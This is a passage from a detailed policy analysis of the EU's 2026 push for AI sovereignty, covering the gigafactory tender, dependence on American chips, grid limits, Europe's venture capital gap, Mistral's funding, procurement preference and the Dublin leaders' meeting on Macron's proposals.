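Deutsche Telekom is one of the main German contenders, along with Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's parent group, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026). In November Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, set conditions for taking part because he thought a site built under the EU's terms would have too little work. Bernhard reported this in *Ausverkauft*, along with the news that Telekom's own AI data centre in Munich had sold out, which complicates Höttges's argument. The company is now doubling the number of chips there and expanding the site to 20 megawatts, for just under €250 million. The Munich site was full shortly after it opened, according to LKZ's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (2026).

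The two positions are compatible. Munich is good evidence that German companies will pay for computing power run by a European firm, but the seven gigafactories would have more than 45 times its power. Telekom could expand Munich as customers arrived, whereas a gigafactory has to open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents. Because the gigafactories would be built in two phases, the consortium and the EU will know if a site is half empty in its first year before they pay to expand it.

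EuroHPC JU also lets large foreign companies fill the gap. A consortium can sign up big American cloud companies as anchor customers, which commit early to a large share of the capacity. These companies can run their part of the site themselves, and the services they sell from it need not follow the EU's rules on European control.

Open Future argued that the companies most able to make the sites profitable are the ones whose dominance the plan is meant to reduce. A Commission study found that data centre owners already often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because those contracts recover the investment faster. Bidders must explain how they will attract more European customers over time, but a consortium with bank loans to repay will find it hard to refuse a ten-year contract from Microsoft and wait for European start-ups. If it accepts, those start-ups might end up renting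 the same chips from Microsoft.

Open Future also questioned whether Europe needs such large sites, because public money for them steers European AI towards work that uses them. The need depends on how many European companies want to train very large models. Several smaller data centres would often work just as well for inference.

### American chips in European buildings

The objection that the chips will be American is the hardest to answer, because it is true. All the chips on EuroHPC JU's list of performance scores come from Nvidia, AMD or Google. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, to help secure supplies, according to european.cloud (2026). Stan (2026) made the same point about the chips in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* on the day the call opened. Much of the €30 billion will therefore go to American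 companies.

The supporters' best reply is that control over a data centre matters even when the chips are foreign. If a French hospital rents computing power from an American cloud company, that company can cut off the service or raise its price, and American courts may be able to demand the data. In a gigafactory, a European-controlled company leads the project, staff in the EU run the systems, and the operating data has to stay under EU law. The US government could block future chip deliveries, but it would struggle to take back chips already installed. Europe therefore gains technological sovereignty until the chips are out of date, perhaps for five years or so.

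EuroHPC JU does much less to encourage European chips. Bidders have to plan for European software within four years of opening, but planning for European chips is optional and applies only if the chips are competitive. Under the published weights, a bid can earn at most six points out of 100 for European autonomy and technology under that heading, and chips are just one part of it. A bid can earn up to 12.5 points for its number of H100-equivalents. A bidder who chose a slower European chip would probably lose more points on scale and price than the choice could earn.

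This is sensible, since customers won't rent slow chips to support European industry. But it means the gigafactories won't create much of a market for European chip designers. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Seven gigafactories would change who runs some of that infrastructure, but mostly the same companies would make the hardware.

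### Waiting for electricity

The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 named delays in grid connections as one of the main limits on new data centres, along with shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. Asianet Newsable's report on it cited Denmark and Finland as countries where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support. Both are possible hosts for a medium gigafactory. In France, even the government's "fast track" sites need three to four years for a very large connection, at least twice the 18 months a winning consortium will have.

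The gigafactories are easier to connect than those sites, though. A medium one needs 15 to 30 megawatts to open and 120 at full size, compared with more than 700 for a French fast-track connection. Independent experts will score the power supply in every bid, and any bid that scores below five out of eight on it will be rejected. This favours consortia that already have land with a connection.

Some bidders may also split a gigafactory across several sites, because a few small grid connections are easier to get than one large one. Nokia, the Finnish telecoms equipment maker, and four other companies have proposed a single gigafactory spread across Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site they have yet to choose, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). But spreading the chips too thinly would make it harder to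 train a leading model, so EuroHPC JU requires at least one site in each group to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

With the newest chips, that main site might need only about 30 megawatts. Because the call sets its minimum in an outdated unit, a consortium that can't get 120 megawatts in time can ask to start with less and still qualify. The electricity problem is therefore more likely to limit the gigafactories' growth after 2028 than to stop them from opening, provided that the consortia have a connection before they win. Those that join the queue only afterwards will almost certainly be late.

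## Capital and customers for European AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The gigafactories would rent out computing power, so European AI companies would still need money to pay the rent and, eventually, enough customers to cover it. Atomico, a London venture capital firm, expects European technology start-ups of all kinds to raise $81 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025 and the most in any year except 2021 (Saillofest, 2026, *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse*). But American start-ups raised $450 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 7.4 times as much as European ones in the same period, up from 3.4 times as much in 2017.

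### The size of the gap in AI

Most of this money is venture capital, which investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, knowing that many of the companies will fail. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* provides the best comparison for AI alone, covering more than 33,000 companies.

| Where the AI companies are | Venture capital in 2025 | Share of the world total |
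|---|---|---|
| United States | $194.0 billion | 75% |
| EU | $15.8 billion | 6% |
| China | $13.9 billion | 5% |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | 5% |

American AI companies raised about 12 times as much as those in the EU, or roughly eight times as much relative to the size of the two economies. Britain attracted almost as much as all 27 member states together, so figures for "Europe" tend to overstate the EU's funding.

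The OECD's count ends in 2025. KPMG (2026) compared the same regions for the second quarter of 2026, but included Britain in Europe and covered every industry. Venture investors put $144.9 billion into American companies, $35.1 billion into Chinese ones and $25.6 billion into European ones. The American total was less than six times the European one, but given the broader scope, this doesn't mean that Europe has caught up in AI.

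European AI start-ups raised a record $23 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IO+'s *The Netherlands benefits from a surge in European AI investment* (2026). In the same six months, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, which GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* described as central to the American boom.

Chinese AI companies attracted less venture capital than EU companies in 2025, yet Chinese and American models have repeatedly swapped places at the top of the performance rankings since early that year, according to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. In April 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported from the same index that the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than three percentage points, although American private investment was 23 times China's.

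A shortage of venture capital can't fully explain Europe's position. The OECD's figures leave out government spending and what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba and Tencent can fund AI research from their other businesses, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a $138 billion state-backed fund that China announced in 2025. Europe has few technology companies of that size, so its AI developers depend more on outside investors.

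### Why the largest rounds are so hard to raise

A start-up typically raises a small seed round to build a first version of its product, then a Series A round to find customers, and then larger rounds (such as Series B and C) to expand. According to the OECD, early rounds for AI companies worldwide averaged $11.8 million in 2025, and later rounds averaged $131 million.

A venture fund spreads its money over many companies to survive the failures. If it puts at most 10% of its money into any one company, it needs $118 million to supply all of an average early round and $1.3 billion to supply all of an average later one. Several smaller funds can share a round, but one investor normally has to lead it by negotiating the price and putting in a large part of the money.

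Venture funds get much of their money from pension funds, and EU pension funds hold less than American ones. Pension assets averaged 32% of annual economic output in the EU in the three years to 2022, compared with 173% in the United States, according to *A renewed vision for EU capital markets*, a study by Breen, Bierbaum and Wright (2024) for the think tank New Financial. In France, Germany and several other large member states, most contributions from today's workers go straight to today's pensioners, so they don't build up into a large fund that can be invested. If pension funds put 1% of their assets into venture capital, American funds would contribute about €415 billion and EU funds about €51 billion.

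Insurers also have large savings to invest. But EU rules require them to hold more of their own capital against shares in an unlisted company than against a government bond, because the shares are more likely to lose value. The requirement protects policyholders, but Macron criticised this kind of rule in May.

Investors also need a way to get their money out, usually by selling when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. EU stock markets were worth €10 trillion in 2022 and were split among 22 exchange groups, while American markets were worth €36 trillion and split among seven. LightOn, a French company that the OECD describes as the first European developer of large language models to go public, listed in 2024 at a valuation of about €50 million. An investor who has put about €100 million into a single company will want a bigger market, and may press the company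 to list in New York.

Investors also face 27 sets of national rules. A fund that invests in five member states has to check its shareholder rights, and what it could recover in a bankruptcy, under five different sets of laws. The cost of doing so can put off a fund with €50 million, though it is only a nuisance to one with €1 billion.

Small rounds aren't easy to raise either. Fewer than one in ten seed-stage start-ups reach Series A, according to Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe’s unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026), which reported an analysis of more than 81,000 funding rounds. Most start-ups fail everywhere, so that rate alone doesn't show that Europe is worse. Funding totals are better evidence. American companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 81% of it in rounds of at least $100 million, according to Axios (2026). That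 leaves up to $78 billion raised in smaller rounds in six months. European start-ups raised about $61 billion in nine months in rounds of every size, based on Atomico's figures. The two counts come from different firms, so the comparison is rough, but Europe seems to trail in ordinary rounds as well as in giant ones.

Keeping European venture capital at home wouldn't close the gap with the United States. By the OECD's count, EU venture investors put $14.5 billion into AI companies around the world in 2025, slightly less than EU companies received. Even if they had invested all of it in Europe, it would have been less than a tenth of what American companies raised. The extra money would have to come from pension funds, insurers, households or governments that don't yet invest much in young companies.

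### How far Mistral has got

Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, briefed EU leaders in Dublin, has raised more than most European companies can. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. By June 2026 Mistral was discussing a valuation of about €20 billion, according to Dina's *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (2026). In September 2026 it announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company called this the largest sale of new shares by any European technology company.

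Those valuations include the new money, so investors got about a seventh of the company in each round. A founder who owned 10% before the ASML round and has bought no shares since would now own about 7.3%.

Samsung Electronics, the South Korean chip and phone maker, led the 2026 round. Von der Leyen wrote in *Political Guidelines*, her 2024 programme for the Commission, that innovative European companies shouldn't have to look to the United States or Asia to finance their expansion. Two years later, the most prominent of them turned to Samsung. But the round also included European public money from the Scaleup Europe Fund, Luxembourg and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. All the investors together bought only about a seventh of the company, so Samsung didn't gain control of it.

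Mistral plans to spend the money on research, computing capacity and expansion abroad, but computing alone could use all of it. At Macron's figure of €50 billion per gigawatt, €3 billion would pay for 60 megawatts, half the full size of a medium gigafactory. A company that wants large data centres of its own therefore has to borrow as well, or keep renting capacity.

OpenAI's $122 billion round was about 35 times as large as Mistral's, and the difference in revenue is even greater. Stanford's index, as Oninvest summarised it, put annual revenue at about $25 billion for OpenAI, about $19 billion for Anthropic and less than $500 million for Mistral. If Mistral's revenue were $500 million, its September valuation would be about 49 times that. Its sales may well have grown since the index came out, but even if they had doubled, investors would have paid 24 times revenue in the expectation of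 customers Mistral doesn't have yet.

Mistral's models also trail the strongest public models, which in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In September the newest general models on Mistral's website were Medium 3.5 and Small 4. The company heavily promotes its open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own machines, but the best open-weight models come from China. A bank that wanted to run a model in its own building and cared only about capability would probably choose a Chinese one.

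Mistral competes mostly by offering customers control. It provides the model, computing capacity and software together, and customers can keep their data within their own organisation. It has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, though ASML's business is weaker evidence of demand because ASML also owns a large stake in Mistral. The strategy is sensible for a company that can't outspend the leaders, but it depends on finding customers who have good reason to avoid American and Chinese suppliers, or whose work doesn't need the strongest model, and governments are the obvious candidates.

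### Where €10 trillion and €470 billion come from

In August 2026, von der Leyen addressed the shortage of capital at the annual meeting of Medef, France's largest employers' federation. She called European savings "lazy" because households kept €10 trillion in bank deposits. She said the Commission's proposals could unlock up to €470 billion of investment, according to the transcript in Grabien's *EU President Von der Leyen Calls Savings ‘Lazy’*.

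The €10 trillion figure comes from the European Commission's *Savings and investments union* (2025), which described it as about 70% of household savings. Breen and colleagues put deposits at 34% of households' financial assets. Both shares can be right if the Commission defines savings much more narrowly, for example by leaving out pensions and insurance. The €10 trillion is also about a third of Macron's figure of nearly €30 trillion in savings.

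Calling these deposits "lazy" is unfair, because banks lend most of the money to home buyers and companies. If savers moved €1 trillion into shares and investment funds, banks would have less to lend, or would have to find the money elsewhere. AI developers would probably still gain, since banks are reluctant to finance innovative companies, as the strategy text published by the Council of the EU acknowledged. Companies that depend on bank credit, such as a bakery that needs an overdraft, might not gain.

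The €470 billion figure began as a thought experiment by Breen and colleagues in January 2024. For each type of financing, they measured activity in every member state relative to the size of its economy, sorted the 27 countries into four groups, and asked what would happen if each country reached the average of the group above. French venture capital, for instance, would rise from 0.4% to 0.8% of the economy, an increase of about €9 billion a year. The increases across all countries and types of financing added up to €468 billion a year.

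Only €41 billion of that is venture capital. Corporate bonds account for €202 billion, initial public offerings for €40 billion, and other share sales and loans to heavily indebted companies for the remaining €185 billion or so. If half of the extra venture capital went to AI, EU AI companies would get about $24 billion more a year. Added to the $15.8 billion they raised in 2025, that would make about $40 billion, a fifth of the American total for that year.

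Much of the €470 billion might not be additional investment. If a car maker sells a bond to replace a bank loan, the sale counts as new activity in the capital markets, even though the company hasn't built anything new. Breen and colleagues wanted companies to rely less on bank loans, so such refinancing was part of their aim.

If the trend from 2014 to 2022 continued, they expected annual financing to be about €156 billion higher by 2030, a third of what they thought possible. They said integrating Europe's capital markets would take decades.

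Politicians were using the figure within months. In spring 2024 Eunews quoted a speaker who promised €470 billion of extra private investment every year "if we completed the Capital Markets Union", the EU's long-running plan for a single capital market. Another speech that year, published by IEU Monitoring (2024), still credited New Financial. Von der Leyen's guidelines of July 2024 gave the figure without a source. Her August 2026 speech also left out "every year" and attributed the gain to EU proposals on securitisation, investment by banks and insurers, and market supervision. The original estimate depended on every country improving in every type of market, and some of that would require pension reform, which national governments control.

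Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, concluded that even with a fully working single market, capital markets could fund only a third of the investment the EU needed for its plans to 2029, according to Agence Europe's *Finance Watch warns EU heading towards investment crisis*.

### The remedies and their legal status

The capital market proposals would make the rules for cross-border investment more uniform and move more supervision to EU level. A pension fund in Denmark could judge an Italian share sale much as it judges a Danish one. No single government can veto the proposals, because they are ordinary EU laws. In August The National reported that governments might agree on them before the end of 2026. At the same Medef meeting, Laurent Solly, the head of an AI start-up in Paris, complained that everyone had known about these problems for three or four years and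 had decided nothing.

The most direct answer to the EU's 27 sets of company rules is a single company form. In 2026 the Commission proposed an optional one, which its supporters call EU Inc. or the "28th regime" because it would exist beside the 27 national forms. Founders in Lisbon and Helsinki could use the same kind of shares and the same founding documents, and an investor who had checked one such company would largely understand the next. This proposal, too, must first become EU law. Even then, member states would keep their own tax rules, which the EU can harmonise only by unanimity, and probably most of their employment law. A fund with investments in five countries would therefore save on legal fees but still need an accountant for each country.

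Public growth funds have made the most progress because they don't require 27 countries to change their laws. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT, combines public and private money so that it can make investments large enough to lead late funding rounds. It co-led a late round for Mistral, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026).

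Mistral was a safe first choice, so it was not a very good test of the fund. Samsung, the American asset manager BlackRock and more than a dozen existing shareholders were also willing to invest, so the fund may have taken a place that another investor would have filled. It would add more by backing a company that had customers and a good product but couldn't find anyone to lead its funding round. That is riskier, and the Commission would have to accept some embarrassing losses. A much bigger fund would also need public money, some of which could come from the proposed European Competitiveness Fund.

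At the Medef meeting, Béatrice Cossa-Dumurgier of the online bank Revolut proposed financing AI directly from people's savings through a European version of the Livret A, a tax-free French savings account capped at €22,950 per person. The audience applauded. The French state uses Livret A deposits to finance social housing, where tenants pay rent every month. A young AI company may pay nothing for ten years and then fail, yet Livret A savers can withdraw their money at any time. Somebody, most likely taxpayers, would have to guarantee the deposits.

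### Governments as customers

A company that earns more has to sell fewer shares. Suppose a group of hospitals agrees to pay an AI company €10 million a year for five years, and the service costs €6 million a year to run. The company can count on €4 million a year, or €20 million in all. Because of that contract, a bank might lend it €12 million for chips, and investors might pay more for its shares because a credible customer has chosen the product.

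The public sector is a very large potential customer. Von der Leyen wrote in her guidelines that public purchasing accounts for 14% of the EU's economy. She estimated that a 1% efficiency gain would save €20 billion a year, which implies annual spending of about €2 trillion.

European governments spend almost none of it on AI. They awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, and Britain awarded $1.6 billion of that. France spent $320 million, an average of $27 million a year. The count probably misses AI that governments buy as part of larger software contracts, and the amounts are growing. Germany committed $207 million in 2024, 40% of its total since 2013. Even so, European governments have so far done little to support AI companies by buying from them.

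The Commission tried to set an example in October 2025 by opening a tender that lets EU institutions buy up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services over six years from up to four suppliers. The tender set minimum standards for such things as who controls the supplier, whether foreign courts could demand the data, and how far the service depends on foreign technology. It didn't exclude bidders by nationality, but American companies would find these standards hard to meet, so the tender favours European suppliers.

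The €180 million is only a maximum, so a supplier can't borrow against orders that EU institutions might never place. If the institutions spent it all and four suppliers shared it equally, each would receive €7.5 million a year. That would help a small cloud company, but it is less than 2% of $500 million, the upper limit of Stanford's estimate of Mistral's revenue. The standards may be more valuable than the money, because if national governments copied them into their own tenders, a company that had qualified once could sell to many ministries with the same paperwork.

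European preference would let public buyers choose a product because it is European. In July 2024 von der Leyen promised to revise the EU's public purchasing law to allow this in certain strategic sectors, but the promise itself did not change the rules for public buyers.

### Higher prices, weaker products and retaliation

The first objection to European preference is that European suppliers can charge more if they know a ministry can't easily choose an American one. For AI services, the added cost would be small at present. A 20% premium on all of Germany's 2024 commitments would have come to about $41 million. The cost would be far higher if governments extended the preference to all cloud services and hardware, where they spend much more and European suppliers are often small.

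Product quality is a bigger problem. A tax office that uses a weaker model will make more mistakes or need more staff, and those costs don't appear in the contract. A supplier with guaranteed customers also has less reason to improve. Supporters can reply that many public tasks, such as sorting letters or summarising documents, don't need the best model, and that several European companies could still compete for each contract. This is convincing for routine work, but much less so for medical research or cyber defence, where a small difference in ability might matter a great deal. A preference for European suppliers that allowed exceptions for such cases would do less damage.

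The United States could also retaliate. It and the EU have both signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which opens many of their public contracts to each other's companies. If Europe closed its contracts to American companies, European firms could lose American contracts or face tariffs. In December 2025, during a dispute over the EU's digital rules, the Office of the US Trade Representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face fees or restrictions. A preference for European suppliers might therefore win Mistral customers in Europe but lose it customers in America. Ireland has particular reason to worry because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reported that the Irish government was still defending American technology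 in late November.

Supporters of preference answer that dependence is also dangerous. The National reported that in 2026 the American government abruptly ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, told the Medef meeting that whoever controls the most powerful models has a "kill switch" and can use it to coerce or punish others. Between 70% and 80% of Europeans use American AI models, so such an order could be very disruptive.

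That episode is a good argument for governments to have a European supplier ready, but it doesn't show that they should buy only from European suppliers. A ministry could use an American model for most of its work and pay Mistral to keep an alternative running for essential services. This would cost more than having one supplier, but it would give Washington less reason to retaliate than a ban on American suppliers. Mistral would get a smaller contract, which is why European companies would prefer a stricter rule.

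### Investing after a fall in AI shares

Macron made his call during the worst period for AI shares in some time. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off.

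At the end of November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. If either company gets into trouble, both lose a source of income. Mistral has this problem on a small scale, because Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and makes the chips it uses.

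A year earlier, Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* had already noted that many people considered the American investment boom a bubble and that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money. It suggested that European policymakers might wonder whether to follow. Those who waited missed a year in which the leading companies' models and revenue improved a lot. But AI companies' shares could still be overpriced even if AI is very useful, as internet shares were in 2000.

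If valuations fall, a European company that needs capital immediately has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Mistral was worth a little over €18 billion before it received new investment in September. If investors had valued it a quarter lower, it would have had to sell about 18% of itself to raise €3 billion, instead of 14%. American and Asian investors may also become more cautious about companies far from home, which strengthens the argument for large European funds. European pensioners and savers would bear the losses if these investments failed. Von der Leyen is encouraging them to take more risk while the Bank of England says that share prices still look "stretched" on some measures.

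If American companies cut their orders, chips and construction should become cheaper. A programme that spreads €50 billion over five years, as Macron proposed, could then buy at the lower prices. One that signed all its contracts in the first year would be stuck with the old prices and with chips that are out of date before the loans are repaid.

Customer contracts carry the least risk of this kind. A government that buys AI services for its hospitals and tax offices gets something it can use even if the Nasdaq falls. A developer with five years of signed orders is better able to survive a year when investors won't buy its shares.

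## The Dublin meeting of 13 November 2026 and Macron's post

António Costa, the president of the European Council, had been planning the Dublin debate since at least July, when he wanted to hold it at one of the year's three remaining leaders' meetings, according to RANE's *EU leaders to hold first dedicated AI debate by year end* (2026), which cited Politico. In his invitation letter, which Stanciuc quoted, he wrote that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" on AI's opportunities and how it would transform Europe's economies.

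The EU passed the AI Act, its main law on AI, in 2024 without a special leaders' meeting. Ministers and the European Parliament could deal with AI while it was mainly a matter of regulation. By the summer of 2026, it had become a matter of "national security and geopolitical influence", subjects that presidents and prime ministers like to handle themselves. The phrase is Politico's, and Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* repeated it.

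The leaders also received a steering note, a paper that sets out what they are supposed to discuss. Its main point was dependence. Companies outside Europe supply computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). A European company that wants to build an AI product can find staff, data and electricity at home, but it has to import or rent most of the rest. (Even the electricity needs work, because the note also called for clean energy at affordable prices.)

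The note also applied this point to capital. European investors had yet to match some of the large, risky investments in AI, and investors from outside the EU often made them instead, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026). Samsung had led Mistral's funding round two months earlier. The leaders therefore came to Dublin with a view of the problem very close to Macron's.

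### Mensch, Hinton and the Ukraine talks

Two outsiders joined the discussion. Arthur Mensch of Mistral was due to talk about Europe's position in global AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose Nobel-winning research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, was due to cover safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the wider effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026).

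Xinhua and EconoTimes reported what Mensch spoke about but did not quote him. He runs a company that needs computing power, capital and European customers, the three things Macron was requesting. Two days later, Macron said that a gigawatt of capacity would let Mistral "stay in the competition" or even go further, as Njeh reported. The leaders of 26 other countries therefore heard about Europe's position from the head of a French company that stands to gain a great deal if they agree with Macron, though he may well be right.

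Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*). The Danish tabloid B.T. ran a headline saying that AI will kill us in three years, but Hinton's warning in the article is milder, concerns control and gives no date. He said he had been going around telling people that these systems will become smarter than us and that we should really worry (Sanganee, 2026, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*).

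A leader who took Hinton seriously might want every developer to slow down until somebody knows how to control the systems, which is hard to reconcile with Macron's request for speed. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed how Europe could build its industry and make sure companies develop the technology responsibly.

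The meeting dealt with Ukraine as well as AI. President Volodymyr Zelenskiy was already in Dublin for a larger summit of about 50 European leaders on 12 November, and two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, flew in to meet him after talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow. Stanciuc reported that this put Ukraine on the leaders' programme. By early Friday morning, Euronews had published *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026). By the evening, the Slovak news agency TASR had also reported that Ukraine overshadowed AI at the summit, in Teraz.sk's *Diskusie o Ukrajine zatienili na summite EÚ tému umelej inteligencie* (2026).

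The results on Ukraine were also more concrete than those on AI. That afternoon Costa named the members of a European negotiating team: the EU institutions, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. EconoTimes noted that the European Council called this line-up a proposal in its own account.

European leaders can move quickly, at least when events force them to. Peace talks that might go ahead without them create a deadline, and naming a team costs very little. An AI programme costs tens of billions of euros, and a government that fails to agree to one faces no obvious immediate consequence. Ukraine also needs money from the same national budgets. Two weeks later, the leaders were due to discuss Ukraine's financing for 2027 and beyond.

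### What the post asked for

According to Xinhua's paraphrase of his post on X, Macron called for more investment and faster decisions, and wanted Europe's AI companies to be able to find chips, money and buyers "within Europe". The paraphrase included no amounts, payers or deadlines, though Macron gave some of these in his statement of 15 November. It is also unclear what he meant by "within Europe", which greatly affects what he was calling for.

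The phrase could cover computing power from any data centre on European soil, including one that Amazon owns. If so, the €109 billion pledged in 2025, mostly from abroad, would already meet much of the request. Macron's later statement suggests a stricter reading, because he wanted a common European strategy for building data centres and part of the capacity reserved for European users.

A reservation could work in different ways. The owner of a data centre might have to keep, say, a fifth of its chips for European companies, even if some chips sat idle. Or European companies might get the first chance to rent any available chips, and the owner could offer them to anyone if no European company paid within a month. The fixed share is better for a start-up that doesn't yet know how much computing it will need, but the owner loses money on idle chips and will probably raise prices for everyone.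 Macron didn't specify which kind of reservation he meant or what price European users would pay.

He also left unclear whether his gigawatt would be in addition to the seven planned gigafactories, which would together have at least 930 megawatts at full size. The figures are close enough that they could refer to the same capacity. If they don't, Europe would be building roughly twice as much and would need to fund both.

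Macron wanted the gigawatt before the end of 2028 and the money mobilised "as quickly as possible", but he spread the €50 billion over five years. If it arrived in equal parts from the end of 2026, about €20 billion would be available by his deadline, enough for 400 megawatts at his price, and the rest would follow by the end of 2031. To meet the deadline, investors would have to provide most of the money in the first two years, or the builders would have to borrow it and repay it later. His figure might also include several years of electricity and staff costs, in which case less would be needed before the site opens.

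On capital, Macron pointed to an existing public-private scale-up fund for the largest investments and a planned fund for technological sovereignty. He gave no amount for either. An established company such as Mistral could use the scale-up fund. Neither fund is obviously meant for a founder who needs €2 million to build a first product, although Europe trails the United States in ordinary funding rounds as well as very large ones.

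His request for customers could mean two different policies. One would make it easier to sell across the EU, so that a start-up in Lisbon could sell in Helsinki without hiring a Finnish lawyer. Hardly any government would object to that. The other would require public bodies, such as Finnish ministries, to favour European suppliers, which several northern governments dislike. A short post can appeal to supporters of both policies, but a draft law would have to specify which one is meant. In February Macron had asked for minimum percentages of European content, so he presumably still wanted the second.

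Faster decisions would help most with the money, because governments are still negotiating the long-term budget that is supposed to pay for much of this. They would do less for a developer waiting for an electricity connection, because even if leaders tell officials to process permits sooner, the grid operator still has to build the substation. In February Macron had proposed using enhanced cooperation to get around reluctant governments, and gave them until June. Xinhua reported no such threat in November.

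### Where the other leaders stood

EU leaders in Dublin shared many of the views in Macron's post. Costa said that Europe had to use AI more quickly, reduce its critical dependencies and mobilise more public and private investment. He expected the next long-term budget, particularly the European Competitiveness Fund, to play a decisive role. Two days later, Macron said he would defend his own strategy in the budget talks. Von der Leyen brought up the gigafactories, estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting.

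Agreement among these three is less significant than it sounds, because the national governments that would pay are harder to persuade. Costa and von der Leyen lead EU institutions and don't have to justify a larger contribution to national taxpayers.

The German and Dutch governments have found it easier to support cooperation between companies than joint funding. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government had not backed Macron's proposal for joint borrowing in February, though Germany was willing to take part in the Paris technology meeting in December and hopes to host a large gigafactory. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, agreed to host the Paris meeting with Macron, but the Netherlands was not among the 18 countries that had joined the gigafactory purchase when the call for bids opened.

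Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, hosted the leaders and had a different reason to be careful. Ireland also wants European start-ups to have more customers, but it doesn't want to lose the American technology companies based there. It can support Macron's request for customers as long as that means improving the single market. A rule that pushed American suppliers out of public contracts would hurt Ireland more than most other countries.

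The distinctively French idea was that European companies should get priority for chips and public contracts, and that Europeans should borrow together to pay for it. Costa's list began with the use of AI, and he showed no clear preference about who makes it. If a Spanish hospital bought an American model to read its scans, that would be the faster adoption Costa asked for, but it would also create another dependency and do nothing to advance Macron's goals.

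### The argument for hurrying

Macron's case for urgency depends on three claims: that the advantage of those leading in AI grows the longer Europe waits, that dependence on foreign suppliers is dangerous, and that public money can close the gap.

According to this argument, the advantage grows because a company with the best model attracts more customers and investors, then uses their money to buy more chips and train a better model. The American lead over Europe in start-up funding has more than doubled since 2017, which is consistent with this.

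A growing lead in money doesn't have to produce a growing lead in ability, though. If training costs keep falling at the rate the Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated (nearly fourfold a year), a European company with a tenth of an American rival's training budget could match the rival's current model in about 20 months, even if its own budget never grew. With a hundredth of the rival's budget, it would need about 40 months, so a tenfold increase in the American lead in money would only double the delay. Chinese developers have done much better than that, coming very close to the American leaders with a small fraction of the private investment.

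The calculation assumes that the follower can learn or reinvent the leading companies' methods, and that progress continues at a steady pace. If the best models speed up research on their successors, progress would accelerate, and by the time a company 20 months behind had matched today's best model, the leading companies might be much further ahead than they are now. This is the best reason to think that Europe has little time, but it is a prediction about AI research that political leaders can't check before they have to decide.

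In September, a group that included Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, a former EU commissioner, had published a strategy that similarly argued Europe had one year to act. The group wanted Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026). One forecast puts the world's capacity at 40 gigawatts by then, which would make Europe's share 6 gigawatts. Macron's gigawatt, added to the quarter of a gigawatt that Europe is thought to have, would be about 3% of the total, so his target should seem much too low to anyone who believes that the lead compounds.

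The danger of dependence is easier to demonstrate. According to Semafor, the US secretary of state has told diplomats to play down the idea that Washington holds a "kill switch" over AI. They will struggle to persuade anyone now that the US has ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access.

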